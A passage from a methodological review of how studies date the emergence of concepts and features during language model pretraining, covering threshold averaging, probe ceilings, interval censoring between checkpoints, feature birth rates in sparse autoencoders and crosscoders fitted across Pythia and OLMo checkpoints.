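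A single date for a model with many layers usually involves averaging over the layers, and the average can fall at a time when little was happening. In Wang and colleagues' study of word frequency, decodability rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five of Pythia 1B's layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. Weighting these 13 layers equally would give an average date of about step 250, when decodability was not rising fastest in any of them. Wang and colleagues show the spread of dates over layers beside each average, so readers can see the two groups.

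Reblitz-Richardson does the averaging in the other order, dating the mean curve instead of averaging the layers' dates. The moral-content study applied this rule to four tasks:

| Task | Date | Mean accuracy at step 36,000 | Classifier using words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content, easy pairs | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2,000 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Moral content, context-dependent pairs | 5,000 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
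| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 6,000 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

A threshold of 0.70 is a stricter test for the harder tasks. In a simplified model where each layer jumps straight from chance to its final accuracy, 7 of the 16 layers would have to jump before the mean reached 0.70 for the easy moral pairs, compared with 12 for the context-dependent pairs. Some of the 4,000-step gap between the two dates could therefore come from the harder task's lower final accuracy. Using the halfway point between chance and the final score would make the two tasks more comparable, but it would also make the dates depend on the endpoint.

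The tasks also emerge in order of how easily the classifier that uses words alone can separate them, starting with the easiest, so the order may partly reflect vocabulary.

Averaging over random seeds, which set how the examples are split into training and test sets, has a similar effect. The four seeds for the context-dependent pairs gave dates of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The published date of 5,000 is when their mean curve crosses the threshold, but no seed gave that date, so the range of 4,000 to 7,000 is more informative.

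### When the probe reaches its ceiling

None of these rules can detect a change that happens after the score levels off. On the easy moral pairs, mean accuracy was 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000, so the probe showed almost no change for nearly nine tenths of the period studied.

A representation can keep changing after its score flattens near the ceiling. In the earlier model of two classes, accuracy depends on d/s, the distance between the class averages in units of noise. Doubling d/s from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 69% to 84%, but doubling it from 4 to 8 raises accuracy only from 97.7% to almost 100%.

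Choosing tasks because the finished model does well on them makes this problem more likely. It favours tasks that a probe can solve almost perfectly, many of which will be easy enough to reach the ceiling early, and tends to exclude tasks on which the model is still improving at the end. Most learning could then appear to happen in the first few thousand steps, even if the model keeps learning harder things throughout training.

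Reblitz-Richardson proposes a measure called fragility to follow what happens after probe accuracy levels off. The method is to train a probe as usual and then add random noise to the activity of the test examples, at strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The critical noise is the lowest strength at which accuracy falls below 60%. If accuracy stays at or above 60% at every strength, the critical noise is recorded as 100. A low critical noise means the representation is fragile.

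In these raw units, mean critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. At the later step, it was about seven times as high in the late layers as in the early ones. But the size of the activity also grows about eightfold from early to late layers, so noise of a given strength disturbs an early layer much more.

For example, a layer with d = 4 and s = 1 has an accuracy of 97.7%, and added noise of about 7.8 lowers it to 60%. If all the activity is divided by eight, accuracy stays at 97.7% because the classes are just as well separated relative to their own noise, but added noise of only about 1 now lowers it to 60%. The layer looks eight times as fragile, although only the scale of its representation has changed.

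Reblitz-Richardson found and corrected this problem by rescaling every layer to the same typical size before training the probe and adding noise:

| Measure, easy moral pairs | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.942 | 0.953 |
| Mean critical noise, raw | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Mean critical noise, rescaled | 13.8 | 15.0 |

With the corrected measure, the apparent growth in fragility disappears, and the ratio between late and early layers falls to about two. This largely agrees with accuracy, which changed little after step 4,000 on this training run.

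The paper still recommends raw critical noise for comparing one layer across checkpoints, on the grounds that the scale within a layer is fixed. That seems wrong for training histories, because a layer's scale can change as the model trains. Rescaling removed the decline over time as well as most of the difference between layers, which suggests the scale did change.

The best support for fragility comes from another experiment. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on non-moral prose by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was 74 to 75% in all three cases. After correction for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the other texts. Fragility may therefore detect differences that accuracy misses, but the 95% interval for the gap between fables and repeated statements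 runs from 0.01 to 0.91, so the effect could be very small.

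## What is lost between saved checkpoints

A study can test for emergence only at the checkpoints it has, however it defines emergence. If a probe's score is below the threshold at one checkpoint and above it at the next, researchers know only that the score crossed the threshold somewhere between the two. This limitation is called interval censoring.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients they see only at clinic visits. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, developed the standard statistical treatment for an event that researchers look for at inspection times t₁, t₂, …, tₘ. With checkpoints as the inspections, there are three cases:

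| Observation | Emergence date | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Concept already present at the first checkpoint | t₁ or earlier | left-censored |
| Concept first present at checkpoint k | after tₖ₋₁, and no later than tₖ | interval-censored |
| Concept absent at every checkpoint | after tₘ, or never | right-censored |

### When the first checkpoint comes late

*Child development with the D-score* illustrates left censoring with a classic study of how babies learn to walk. Five of the 21 babies were already stepping when observation began at about 13 weeks of age, so the table of results leaves their starting ages blank. When a representation is already present at the first checkpoint, studies of training usually record that checkpoint as its starting point.

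In Xu's study of attention heads, the problem is worst for OLMoE, whose first public checkpoint comes at 20 billion tokens. By then, the model already had five induction heads, at least 30 heads that attend to the previous token and at least 30 that attend to the current one. Xu dates all of these heads to that checkpoint and describes them as simultaneous, but they could have formed billions of tokens apart and in any order.

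The table below converts some of Xu's dates for induction heads and attention sinks into intervals, in billions of tokens. Each interval runs from the previous checkpoint to Xu's date.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 1.1 to 6.3 | 10 to 23 | 20 or earlier |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 1.1 to 6.3 | 117 to 264 | 20 to 41 |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 80 to 300 | 117 to 264 | 104 to 419 |
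| 70% of heads are sinks | after 300, or never | 117 to 264 | 838 to 1,677 |

A late first checkpoint also affects comparisons between models. Xu reports that the induction circuit reached its final size at 20 to 23 billion tokens in both OLMo and OLMoE, which were trained on the same dataset. But OLMo developed its third induction head somewhere between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and OLMoE could have developed its third at any time up to 20 billion. The two figures are close partly because OLMoE's public checkpoints begin at 20 billion tokens.

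Pythia needed fewer tokens than OLMo to form three induction heads, since it had three by 6.3 billion tokens and OLMo still had fewer than three at 10 billion. It is unknown whether OLMoE was faster or slower than either.

### Why dates pile up at the same checkpoints

Events that occur between two saved checkpoints are all dated to the later one. Xu gives 22 dates for eight milestones in the three models, and 13 of them fall on three checkpoints: five at 6.3 billion tokens in Pythia, four at 264 billion in OLMo and four at 20 billion in OLMoE. These clusters could come from real bursts of change or from a steady series of events recorded at widely spaced checkpoints.

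Dates taken from saved checkpoints are also too late on average. If an event is equally likely at any step between two checkpoints, the average delay is half the gap. The delay can be much longer when a checkpoint falls just short of a threshold. At 838 billion tokens, 179 of OLMoE's 256 heads (69.9%) were sinks. One more would have passed the 70% milestone, but the published date is the next checkpoint, at 1,677 billion tokens.

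Analysts can instead date an event to the middle of the gap. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* tries both conventions on medical data, because standard software can then analyse the results. The midpoint removes the average delay if events are spread evenly over the gap. But the midpoint depends on the time scale. Between steps 512 and 3,000, it is step 1,756 in linear time and about step 1,240 in log time. Either choice also treats a guess as an exact observation. Reporting the interval avoids both problems.

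### When the order of two events is unknown

Suppose event A happened after step L₁ and by step R₁, and event B happened after L₂ and by R₂. We can be certain that A came first only if R₁ ≤ L₂. In that case, the lag between them is at least L₂ − R₁ and less than R₂ − L₁. If the two intervals overlap, the checkpoints alone do not determine the order.

In Pythia, three induction heads and the 10% milestone for sinks all appear between steps 512 and 3,000. Xu rightly attributes this coincidence to the checkpoint grid and says that separating the two events would require finer checkpoints. Pythia's developers did release checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and Xu's noise test shows that the first induction head had formed by step 1,000.

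Counting the sinks at step 1,000 might settle the order. If there were none, the first induction head formed before any sink. Otherwise, the order would remain unknown, because Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000.

Xu's main claim about order concerns the other two models, OLMo and OLMoE, and the intervals support it. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, while fewer than 10% of its heads were sinks at 117 billion. OLMoE had its induction heads by 20 billion tokens, before 10% of its heads were sinks.

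The size of the lag is less certain. Xu finds that half of all heads became sinks after 11.5 times as many tokens as the induction circuit took to appear in OLMo, and 21 times as many in OLMoE. Each figure is one upper limit divided by another. Given the intervals, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 26 in OLMo, and anything above about 5 in OLMoE. "At least five times" would be a safer summary than Xu's "10–20×". It is also unknown which kind of head appeared first in OLMoE, because nine of its heads were already sinks at the first checkpoint.

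### Estimating the distribution of dates

Researchers who have many interval-censored events can estimate how the dates are distributed, even if they cannot date any single event exactly. *Statistical methodologies for evaluation of the rate of persistence of Ebola virus* applies Turnbull's method to the time until survivors' semen no longer contains the virus. Doctors can check for the virus only when a survivor comes in for a test.

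Suppose researchers train a model four times from different random starts and save different checkpoints in each run. A concept emerges between steps 512 and 1,000 in runs A and B, between 512 and 3,000 in run C, and between 1,000 and 2,000 in run D. Turnbull's estimator can use these intervals to estimate the distribution of emergence times.

1. Find the intervals that can carry probability. Each one starts at a lower limit in the data and ends at an upper limit, with no other limit in between. Here they are 512 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 2,000.
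2. Give them equal probabilities to start with, 0.5 each.
3. Divide each run among the intervals it is compatible with, in proportion to the current probabilities. Runs A and B belong entirely to the earlier interval and D to the later one. C counts as half a run in each, so the totals are 2.5 and 1.5 runs.
4. Divide by the number of runs to get new probabilities, 0.625 and 0.375, and repeat from step 3 until they stop changing.

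The probability of the earlier interval goes from 0.5 to 0.625, 0.656 and 0.664, and settles at 2/3. If F(t) is the probability that the concept has emerged by step t, the method looks for the F that maximises

[F(R₁) − F(L₁)] × [F(R₂) − F(L₂)] × … × [F(Rₙ) − F(Lₙ)]

where Lᵢ and Rᵢ are the limits for run i. In the example this product is p × p × 1 × (1 − p), with p for the probability of the earlier interval, and it is largest at p = 2/3. A study that used the first checkpoint after each crossing would have dated run C to step 3,000. The estimator instead divides it in the same ratio as the runs with narrower intervals.

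The estimate does not show where in an interval the events fall, so a smooth curve drawn through it adds an assumption. Gentleman and Geyer (1993) later gave conditions for checking whether a solution maximizes the likelihood and whether it is unique. If every event comes from the same checkpoint grid, the intervals do not overlap and the estimate is the share of events in each gap. The method is therefore most useful for combining runs or studies with different grids.

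It also relies on assumptions that training studies can easily break, including that the events are independent. He and colleagues dated 35 categories of words in one model, but a single reorganisation of that model could move many of those dates together. Several training runs would be much better evidence than several concepts from one run.

Another assumption is that inspection times carry no extra information about the event. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* calls this non-informative censoring. Checkpoint schedules fixed in advance, like Pythia's, meet this condition. A developer who saved a checkpoint whenever the loss dropped would violate it if the concept's emergence caused the drop.

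Each event must also have a single date. *Estimating the distribution of the window period for recent HIV infections* dates when an antibody level crosses a threshold, which is much like dating when a probe's score does. To place the crossing between two measurements, it assumes that the level only rises and that the measurements contain no error. Probe scores contain errors, and concepts can fade after they appear, so the first checkpoint above a threshold may not mark a lasting change.

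### How sparse observation changed the picture of infant development

A single crossing is hard to check for on a sparse grid because the gaps hide any reversals. *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (Adolph, Robinson and colleagues, 2008) measured this effect in babies. Parents of 11 infants recorded every day whether their child had performed each of 32 motor skills, such as sitting, crawling and standing. Their records yielded 261 usable series, each following one skill in one infant.

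The researchers then deleted observations to imitate visits every 2 to 31 days. They tried every possible starting day and filled each gap by carrying the last observation forward. They dated the onset of a skill using a running total that rose on days when the infant performed the skill and decayed on other days, so a single early success did not count as onset.

In the daily records, only 15.7% of the series showed one abrupt change. In the rest, the skill came and went between 3 and 72 times. One infant gained or lost the ability to stand 21 times over several weeks.

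| Time between observations | Series that look like one abrupt change | Average number of switches | Average error in onset age | Errors of more than 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 15.7% | 11.7 | 4.3 days | not given |
| 1 week | about 59% | 2.5 | 6.3 days | 7.7% |
| 1 month | 92.7% | 1.2 | 15.1 days | 37.5% |

The daily records have a baseline error of 4.3 days because Adolph and colleagues shuffled the days within two-week blocks to generate more series for the test of onset ages.

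Most errors in onset age were delays. With weekly observations, 34% of the estimates were too late, compared with 59% with observations every 30 days. The share of estimates that were too early did not change with the interval.

Adolph and Robinson (2011) report in *Sampling Development* that the first small reduction in sampling, from every day to every other day, cut sensitivity to these switches from 100% to 57%.

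Sparse sampling has the opposite effect on continuous measurements. Adolph and colleagues cite work that measured children's height every day. An infant could grow up to 1.65 cm in one day and then not at all for days or weeks, but measurements taken every three months give the familiar smooth growth curve. With sparse checkpoints, a training study may therefore make a head's development look too abrupt if it records only whether the head passes a threshold, or too smooth if it plots a continuous score.

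Researchers could apply the method used on the infant data to neural networks by analysing all of Pythia's checkpoints, then repeating the analysis without most of them to see which conclusions change. The infant error rates themselves do not apply to networks. Babies at the limit of their ability succeed on some days and fail on others, and a network's score near a threshold may fluctuate more or less than that.

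Claims that nothing reversed during training apply only to the checkpoints examined. For example, Xu found no head that stopped being a sink, but would have missed one that stopped and started again between two checkpoints.

### Features that appear and disappear within a gap

Turnbull distinguishes censoring from truncation, in which researchers never learn that a case existed. A feature that appears after one checkpoint and disappears before the next is truncated, so the study undercounts turnover.

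The size of the undercount depends on the gap. Suppose new features appear at a constant rate of b per step and last for exponentially distributed times with a mean of τ steps. A feature that appears u steps before the next checkpoint is still there with probability exp(−u/τ). Over a gap of G steps, the expected number of new features at the next checkpoint is

b × ∫₀ᴳ exp(−u/τ) du = bτ × [1 − exp(−G/τ)]

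The true number of births is bG, so the share detected is

(τ/G) × [1 − exp(−G/τ)]

With a mean lifetime of 2,000 steps, the detected birth rate is 0.79 of the true rate for a gap of 1,000 steps between checkpoints, 0.22 for 9,000 steps and 0.07 for 30,000 steps. In a study with these three gaps, births would appear to become about 12 times rarer, although the true rate never changed. Once the gap is much longer than the lifetime, the number of births detected per gap levels off at bτ, so a longer gap gives a lower detected rate.

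### The fall in feature births in Pythia

These are the first three gaps in the study by Stecher and colleagues, who matched sparse autoencoder features across seven Pythia checkpoints. They report that features "emerge, die, and reorganise" about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

The design limits the birth rates they could have found. A feature counts as born if it is active at a checkpoint and matches nothing at the one before, so there can never be more births than active features. For the 160-million-parameter model, this sets the following limits:

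| Steps | Share of births detected if τ = 2,000 | Features active at the end | Highest birth rate the method can record, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 0.79 | 3,198 | 3.20 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.22 | 3,606 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 to 40,000 | 0.07 | 3,054 | 0.10 |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | 0.05 | 3,115 | 0.08 |
| 80,000 to 120,000 | 0.05 | 2,295 | 0.06 |
| 120,000 to 143,000 | 0.09 | 2,408 | 0.10 |

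Even if the model replaced every feature between each saved checkpoint and the next, the recorded birth rate would fall 8-fold after step 1,000 and 31-fold after step 10,000.

How much of the 40-fold fall this could explain depends on which periods of training are compared. The abstract compares the first 1,000 steps with all later training. The main text describes a 40-fold fall during the first 1,000 steps and a further 10-fold fall afterwards. The study has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so it cannot measure a fall within that period. The main text probably means a fall from the first interval between checkpoints to the second.

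In that case, a mean lifetime of 2,000 steps would account for a 3.6-fold fall, leaving an 11-fold fall unexplained. If features have the same distribution of lifetimes in both periods, the longer gaps can account for at most a 9-fold fall, which is the ratio of the gap lengths, so births really became at least 4.4 times rarer. If the figure instead covers all later training, the five later gaps average 28,400 steps, and the real fall could be as small as 1.4-fold.

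The appendix gives better evidence that births slowed down. It counts each birth once for every token the new feature responds to. By this count, births fell from 1,288,000 in the first gap to 154,000 in the second in the smaller model, and from 1,414,000 to 287,000 in the larger one. The second gap is nine times as long as the first, and a constant process would not produce fewer detected births in a longer gap.

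The size of the slowdown is still uncertain. Broad features add more to this count than narrow ones, and they were about twice as common at step 1,000 as at step 10,000. The first gap also starts from an untrained network, whose random features probably match few later ones.

In the appendix, Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random starts, trained the autoencoders for longer and varied the number of checkpoints at which a feature had to be stable. These checks are useful, but none tests the effect of unequal gaps between checkpoints. Matching features between steps 40,000 and 41,000, both public, would give a birth rate directly comparable with the one for steps 0 to 1,000.

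### When drift looks like death and birth

Long gaps between checkpoints can also lead a study to count births that never happened, because a feature can drift below the correlation of 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues require for a match. Suppose a feature's correlation with its earlier self falls by a factor of 0.97 every 1,000 steps. After 9,000 steps the correlation is 0.76, and the feature still matches. After 30,000 steps it is 0.40, and the study counts one death and one birth, although the feature was present throughout. This error raises the measured birth rate in later training, so it partly offsets the undercount of short-lived features.

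Failed matches caused only by training the autoencoders separately have the opposite effect. If they produced 300 false births in every comparison, they would add 0.3 births per step over a 1,000-step gap but only 0.01 over a 30,000-step gap, which would exaggerate the early rate.

The same errors affect estimates of how long features last. Stecher and colleagues found that features whose firing patterns contain those of other features last longer than features whose patterns contain no others. They estimated survival with Kaplan–Meier curves, which treat the recorded time of each feature's death as exact. Both groups come from the same checkpoints, so the gaps between checkpoints alone are unlikely to have created the difference. The gaps may have reduced it, because the shortest-lived features are missing from the data. But matching across checkpoints may fail more often for features that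 fire rarely, which would make their lives look shorter than they are.

A model with several states would suit these data better, since a feature can both appear and disappear between checkpoints. *Nonparametric Estimation of Transition Intensities in Interval‐Censored Markov Multistate Models Without Loops* provides an estimator for such cases that could follow features from absent to active to gone. The estimator does not allow loops, so a feature that disappeared and later returned would have to count as a new one.

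## Sparse dictionaries fitted to many checkpoints at once

A crosscoder avoids the false births and deaths that come from matching separately trained autoencoders, because it fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders to follow features through a model's layers and to compare models. A feature counts as the same if it fires on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. This suits studies of training, where a direction held fixed across checkpoints often fails to track a feature.

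### One set of features, many decoders

Write hₜ(x) for the activity of checkpoint t when it reads token x. A crosscoder has encoder weights Eₜ and decoder weights Dₜ for each checkpoint, and constants b and cₜ. It first computes one list of feature activations for all the checkpoints together:

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜ hₜ(x) + b)

Here σ sets low values to zero. Each checkpoint's decoder then rebuilds that checkpoint's activity from the shared list:

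ĥₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + cₜ

Training the crosscoder minimises the errors plus a penalty for using many features:

loss = Σₜ ‖hₜ(x) − ĥₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) × ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖)

Dₜ,ᵢ is the vector that feature i adds at checkpoint t, and its length ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖ is the decoder norm. The function Ω increases with the size of the feature's contribution, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 3 on the word "keys". If its decoder norm is 0.1 at step 512 and 1 at step 143,000, the feature adds a vector of length 0.3 to the early reconstruction and 3 to the late one. If the early model did not encode plurals, any contribution there would add error and incur a penalty, so training would push the early norm towards zero. Researchers therefore read the decoder norm as the feature's strength at each checkpoint.

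A dictionary fitted to many checkpoints at once is not anchored to any single one. It can include a feature that exists only early in training, because that feature improves reconstruction at the early checkpoints. A dictionary fitted only to the final model would miss it.

The sum inside σ includes the late checkpoints, so activations at step 143,000 still help determine whether a feature fires when the crosscoder reconstructs step 512. A concept learned late can therefore seem present early if its feature fires on particular words that the early model already encodes, as can also happen with a flexible alignment map.

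*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in crosscoders fitted across layers. Decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers drove each feature's activation. If the same happens across checkpoints, each feature could have its own hidden anchor checkpoint.

### Periods with more checkpoints count for more

The loss has one term per checkpoint, so the influence of a training period depends on how many checkpoints it contains. Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer's activity so that every layer contributes comparably. Rescaling each checkpoint's activity in the same way would make checkpoints contribute comparably, but would not account for the different lengths of training they represent.

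In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. The first 7% of training therefore accounts for 62.5% of the terms in the loss. A feature that helps at the nine checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 9,000 improves more terms than one that helps at the eight from step 47,000 onwards, so it has the advantage when room in the dictionary is limited, even though the later feature lasts 12 times as long.

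Weighting each checkpoint by the length of training it represents would help, but that length depends on whether steps are measured on a linear or a log scale. This grid gives too much weight to the early period on a linear scale. On a log scale, it gives too much to the period after step 1,000, which has nearly three checkpoints per doubling of the step count, compared with one before. Fitting the crosscoder once with each weighting would show which features depend on the choice.

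Ge and colleagues refitted a crosscoder to every second checkpoint and found nearly the same overall pattern. This is a useful check on resolution, but it doesn't test the effect of weighting the sample toward early training, because 10 of the 16 remaining checkpoints still come before step 10,000.

He and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of checkpoints matters. They fitted crosscoders to the weights of the output layer, which has one row of numbers per token, instead of to the model's activity, so the method needs no text. They used the same pattern of 32 checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, 24.1% of features were strong early and weak later. This share fell to 0.02% when they fitted a new crosscoder to 32 checkpoints starting at step 256.

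The features themselves depended on including checkpoints close to the start. Cutting off the start of the curves alone does not explain the fall, because the share was still 25.4% when He and colleagues removed everything before step 256 from the original curves. The nine checkpoints before step 256 cover less than 0.1% of training but supplied 28% of the terms in the original loss.

The results also depended on the dictionary's size and penalty. In Pythia 160M, the share of features that persisted throughout training ranged from under 1% to 83% across dictionaries. The period in which the output layer changed most varied much less, falling between steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. He and colleagues therefore treat the shares as rough descriptions and rely more on the timing, which seems right.

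### What a decoder norm measures

Plots of decoder norms often show each feature's curve rescaled to a maximum of 1. This is reasonable because, as He and colleagues point out, only the curve's shape is meaningful, not its height. Multiplying a feature's decoder norms by ten and dividing its activations by ten leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

However, a higher peak late in training would lower the early part of the rescaled curve and could delay the emergence date, as can happen with a threshold set as a fraction of the final score.

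Ge and colleagues also rescale each checkpoint's activity to the same average size, so a feature's norm depends partly on what else is in that activity. In GPT-2, they found that signals for a token's position initially dominate. Features present from the start of training therefore appear weak at first and peak later. Part of this apparent growth comes from the position signals' shrinking share of the activity.

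To check whether the norm tracks how readable a feature is, they trained a separate linear probe at each checkpoint to predict when the feature fires. The probe's error correlated with the decoder norm at −0.867 on average, so features with larger norms were usually easier to read. This supports the use of norms, but the labels came from the crosscoder's shared activations, which later checkpoints help to determine, so even the probes at early checkpoints depend on information from later ones.

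A norm near zero is not proof that a feature is absent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Many features that appeared only in the chat model were also present in the base model. They identified two causes:

- The penalty can shrink a weak contribution to zero even though it would improve the reconstruction.
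- Other features can already reconstruct the same information in one of the models, leaving nothing for the shared feature to add.

Both problems were much smaller when they dropped the penalty and kept only the strongest features in each batch. In a training history, shrinkage would hide a feature's weak early stage, making the feature seem to emerge later and more suddenly. Ge and colleagues' penalty levels off for strong contributions but rises most steeply for weak ones, so it could still hide that early stage.

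### Features in Pythia 160M and 6.9B

Ge and colleagues studied layer 6 of Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of up to 98,304 features, and layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B, with up to 32,768. At each checkpoint, the crosscoders were about as accurate and as sparse as separately trained autoencoders, even though they also kept features aligned across checkpoints.

The features followed two main patterns. Initialisation features exist in the untrained network, drop and recover around step 128, and then gradually fade. Emergent features begin to form mainly around step 1,000 and peak at various later times. The balance between the two depends on the layer. In Pythia 160M, for example, most features in the first two layers exist from initialisation.

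More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme linking varied contexts). The correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.309, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.48, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in peak times. A feature can form at step 1,000 and keep growing for another 100,000 steps, so its peak can come long after it emerges.

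In Pythia 6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Xu found strong induction heads in Pythia 1B by step 1,000, so induction features may appear long after a model first does induction.

One possible reason is that a crosscoder can split a concept over time. In Pythia 160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that fire on long repeated passages and help with induction. Each appears and disappears abruptly, and each exists in a different period. An analyst who traced only the last one would date the concept far too late. Almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000, but larger dictionaries split the concept into more features over the whole run. The number of births and deaths can therefore depend on dictionary size. Ge and colleagues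 describe such splitting as rare and found it mostly among features that fire often.

### Lifetimes counted in checkpoints

Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3:

lifetime of feature i = number of checkpoints t with ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖ > 0.3

This gives a 1-step gap near the start of training the same weight as a 14,000-step gap near the end. The table compares the share of checkpoints with the share of training, using the 32 steps that He and colleagues list, which match the grid Ge and colleagues describe. The log-time column covers training from step 1.

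| Feature present | Checkpoints | Share of checkpoints | Share of steps | Share of log time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to 512 | 11 | 34% | 0.4% | 53% |
| 1,000 to 9,000 | 9 | 28% | 6% | 19% |
| 1,000 to end | 21 | 66% | 99% | 42% |
| 14,000 to end | 12 | 37.5% | 90% | 20% |

A feature that lasts from step 14,000 to the end covers 16 times as many steps as one that lasts from step 1,000 to step 9,000, but its measured lifetime is only a third longer. Features that disappear by step 1,000 can seem to last almost as long as features that cover nine tenths of training.

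Ge and colleagues report that most emergent features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints, or at least 20 of the 32. A feature that first passes the threshold at step 1,000 can last for up to 21 checkpoints, but one that first passes it at step 3,000 can last for only 19, even if it persists through the remaining 98% of training. To exceed 60%, a feature that emerges at step 1,000 or later must appear by step 2,000 and remain at nearly every later checkpoint. The result is therefore stronger evidence of persistence than the 60% figure implies, but it also depends on how early features emerge. Dividing each feature's lifetime by the number of checkpoints after it first appeared would separate the two effects.

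The threshold is also hard to interpret. The formula applies a threshold of 0.3 directly to the norm, so it can correspond to a different strength for each feature. If the norms were rescaled first, the threshold would be 30% of each feature's peak, and the lifetime would depend on how high that peak was.

### The turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues also compared each feature's directions at different checkpoints. Its directions before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to those after it. From then on the directions turned more gradually, and the final ones still resembled those from soon after that step. It is an open question whether this shift comes from what the model is learning, the checkpoint grid or the training schedule.

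Near the same step, the checkpoints switch from doubling the step number each time to being 1,000 steps apart. Suppose directions turned at a constant rate in log time, with similarity multiplied by 0.8 for each doubling. Neighbouring checkpoints would have a similarity of about 0.80 up to step 2,000, but 0.96 between steps 8,000 and 9,000. The directions would seem to settle even though they were still turning at the same rate in log time.

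He and colleagues found a clear example of such an effect in small models they trained. In three of four runs, feature directions seemed to change most between two late checkpoints, but those checkpoints were about 1,600 steps apart, while the previous pair was less than 450 steps apart.

However, uneven spacing alone does not explain the near-orthogonality in Pythia, because it holds across many pairs of checkpoints. If directions changed at a constant rate in log time, those at steps 512 and 2,000 (two doublings apart) should be more similar than those at steps 2,000 and 143,000 (six doublings apart), but the reported pattern is the reverse. A constant rate in linear time would not produce this pattern either. Because of the checkpoint spacing, though, the change can only be dated to somewhere between steps 512 and 2,000.

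The near-orthogonality is also hard to interpret because the average that Ge and colleagues plot covers emergent features, which are weak before step 1,000. The direction of a very short vector may be mostly noise, so the result could mean only that these features had not formed yet. Initialisation features would give a better test because they have substantial norms on both sides of the turning point.

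The training schedule also changes around this time. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, usually increases gradually at the start of training. This warm-up ends at step 1,430 in Pythia. With a linear increase, the sum of the learning rates up to step 2,000 is 14 times the sum up to step 512, although there are only four times as many steps. The model may therefore change much more between these checkpoints than the step counts suggest.

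Ge and colleagues found emergent features rising near step 1,000 in two more Pythia runs with different random seeds, but those runs can't distinguish between the explanations if they share the same grid and warm-up. They found a similar rise in a GPT-2 model from the research centre Stanford CRFM (2021), which released more than 600 checkpoints per run. The centre saved a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 2,000, so the spacing doesn't change at step 1,000. The rise in GPT-2 would be good evidence against a grid effect if Ge and colleagues fitted the crosscoder to evenly spaced checkpoints from that range, but they do not state which GPT-2 checkpoints they chose.

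He and colleagues tested warm-up directly in models with 31 million parameters. When they halved it from 1,430 to 715 steps, change in the output layer's features still peaked at step 1,024. But the neighbouring checkpoints were at steps 512 and 2,048, so the study could have missed a substantial shift. The output layer may also develop differently from the activity in middle layers. They also tried a warm-up of 5,720 steps, but excluded that run because training ended before the warm-up did.

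A decisive test would be to retrain Pythia 160M from the same initial weights with warm-ups of, for example, 715, 1,430 and 2,860 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 6,000. If the turning point moved with the end of warm-up, the schedule would be determining when it occurs. If it stayed near step 1,000 in every run, warm-up would be an unlikely cause. If it disappeared with evenly spaced checkpoints, the original spacing would be the likely explanation.

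### Choosing checkpoints where the model changes

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut fitted crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints instead of sampling the whole run. They studied one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. For each model, they looked for checkpoints where accuracy on subject-verb agreement or the similarity of middle-layer activity shifted, and also included the final one. The main Pythia triplet consists of the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or approximately steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

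They then estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change without that feature. To get the relative indirect effect, they divided the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the total over the three. For example, a feature that detects prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so almost all of its measured effect was in the final model. These scores show when a feature matters most, but not how much. They also don't distinguish helping from hurting, so a feature that first worked against the correct verb and later supported it could look equally important throughout.

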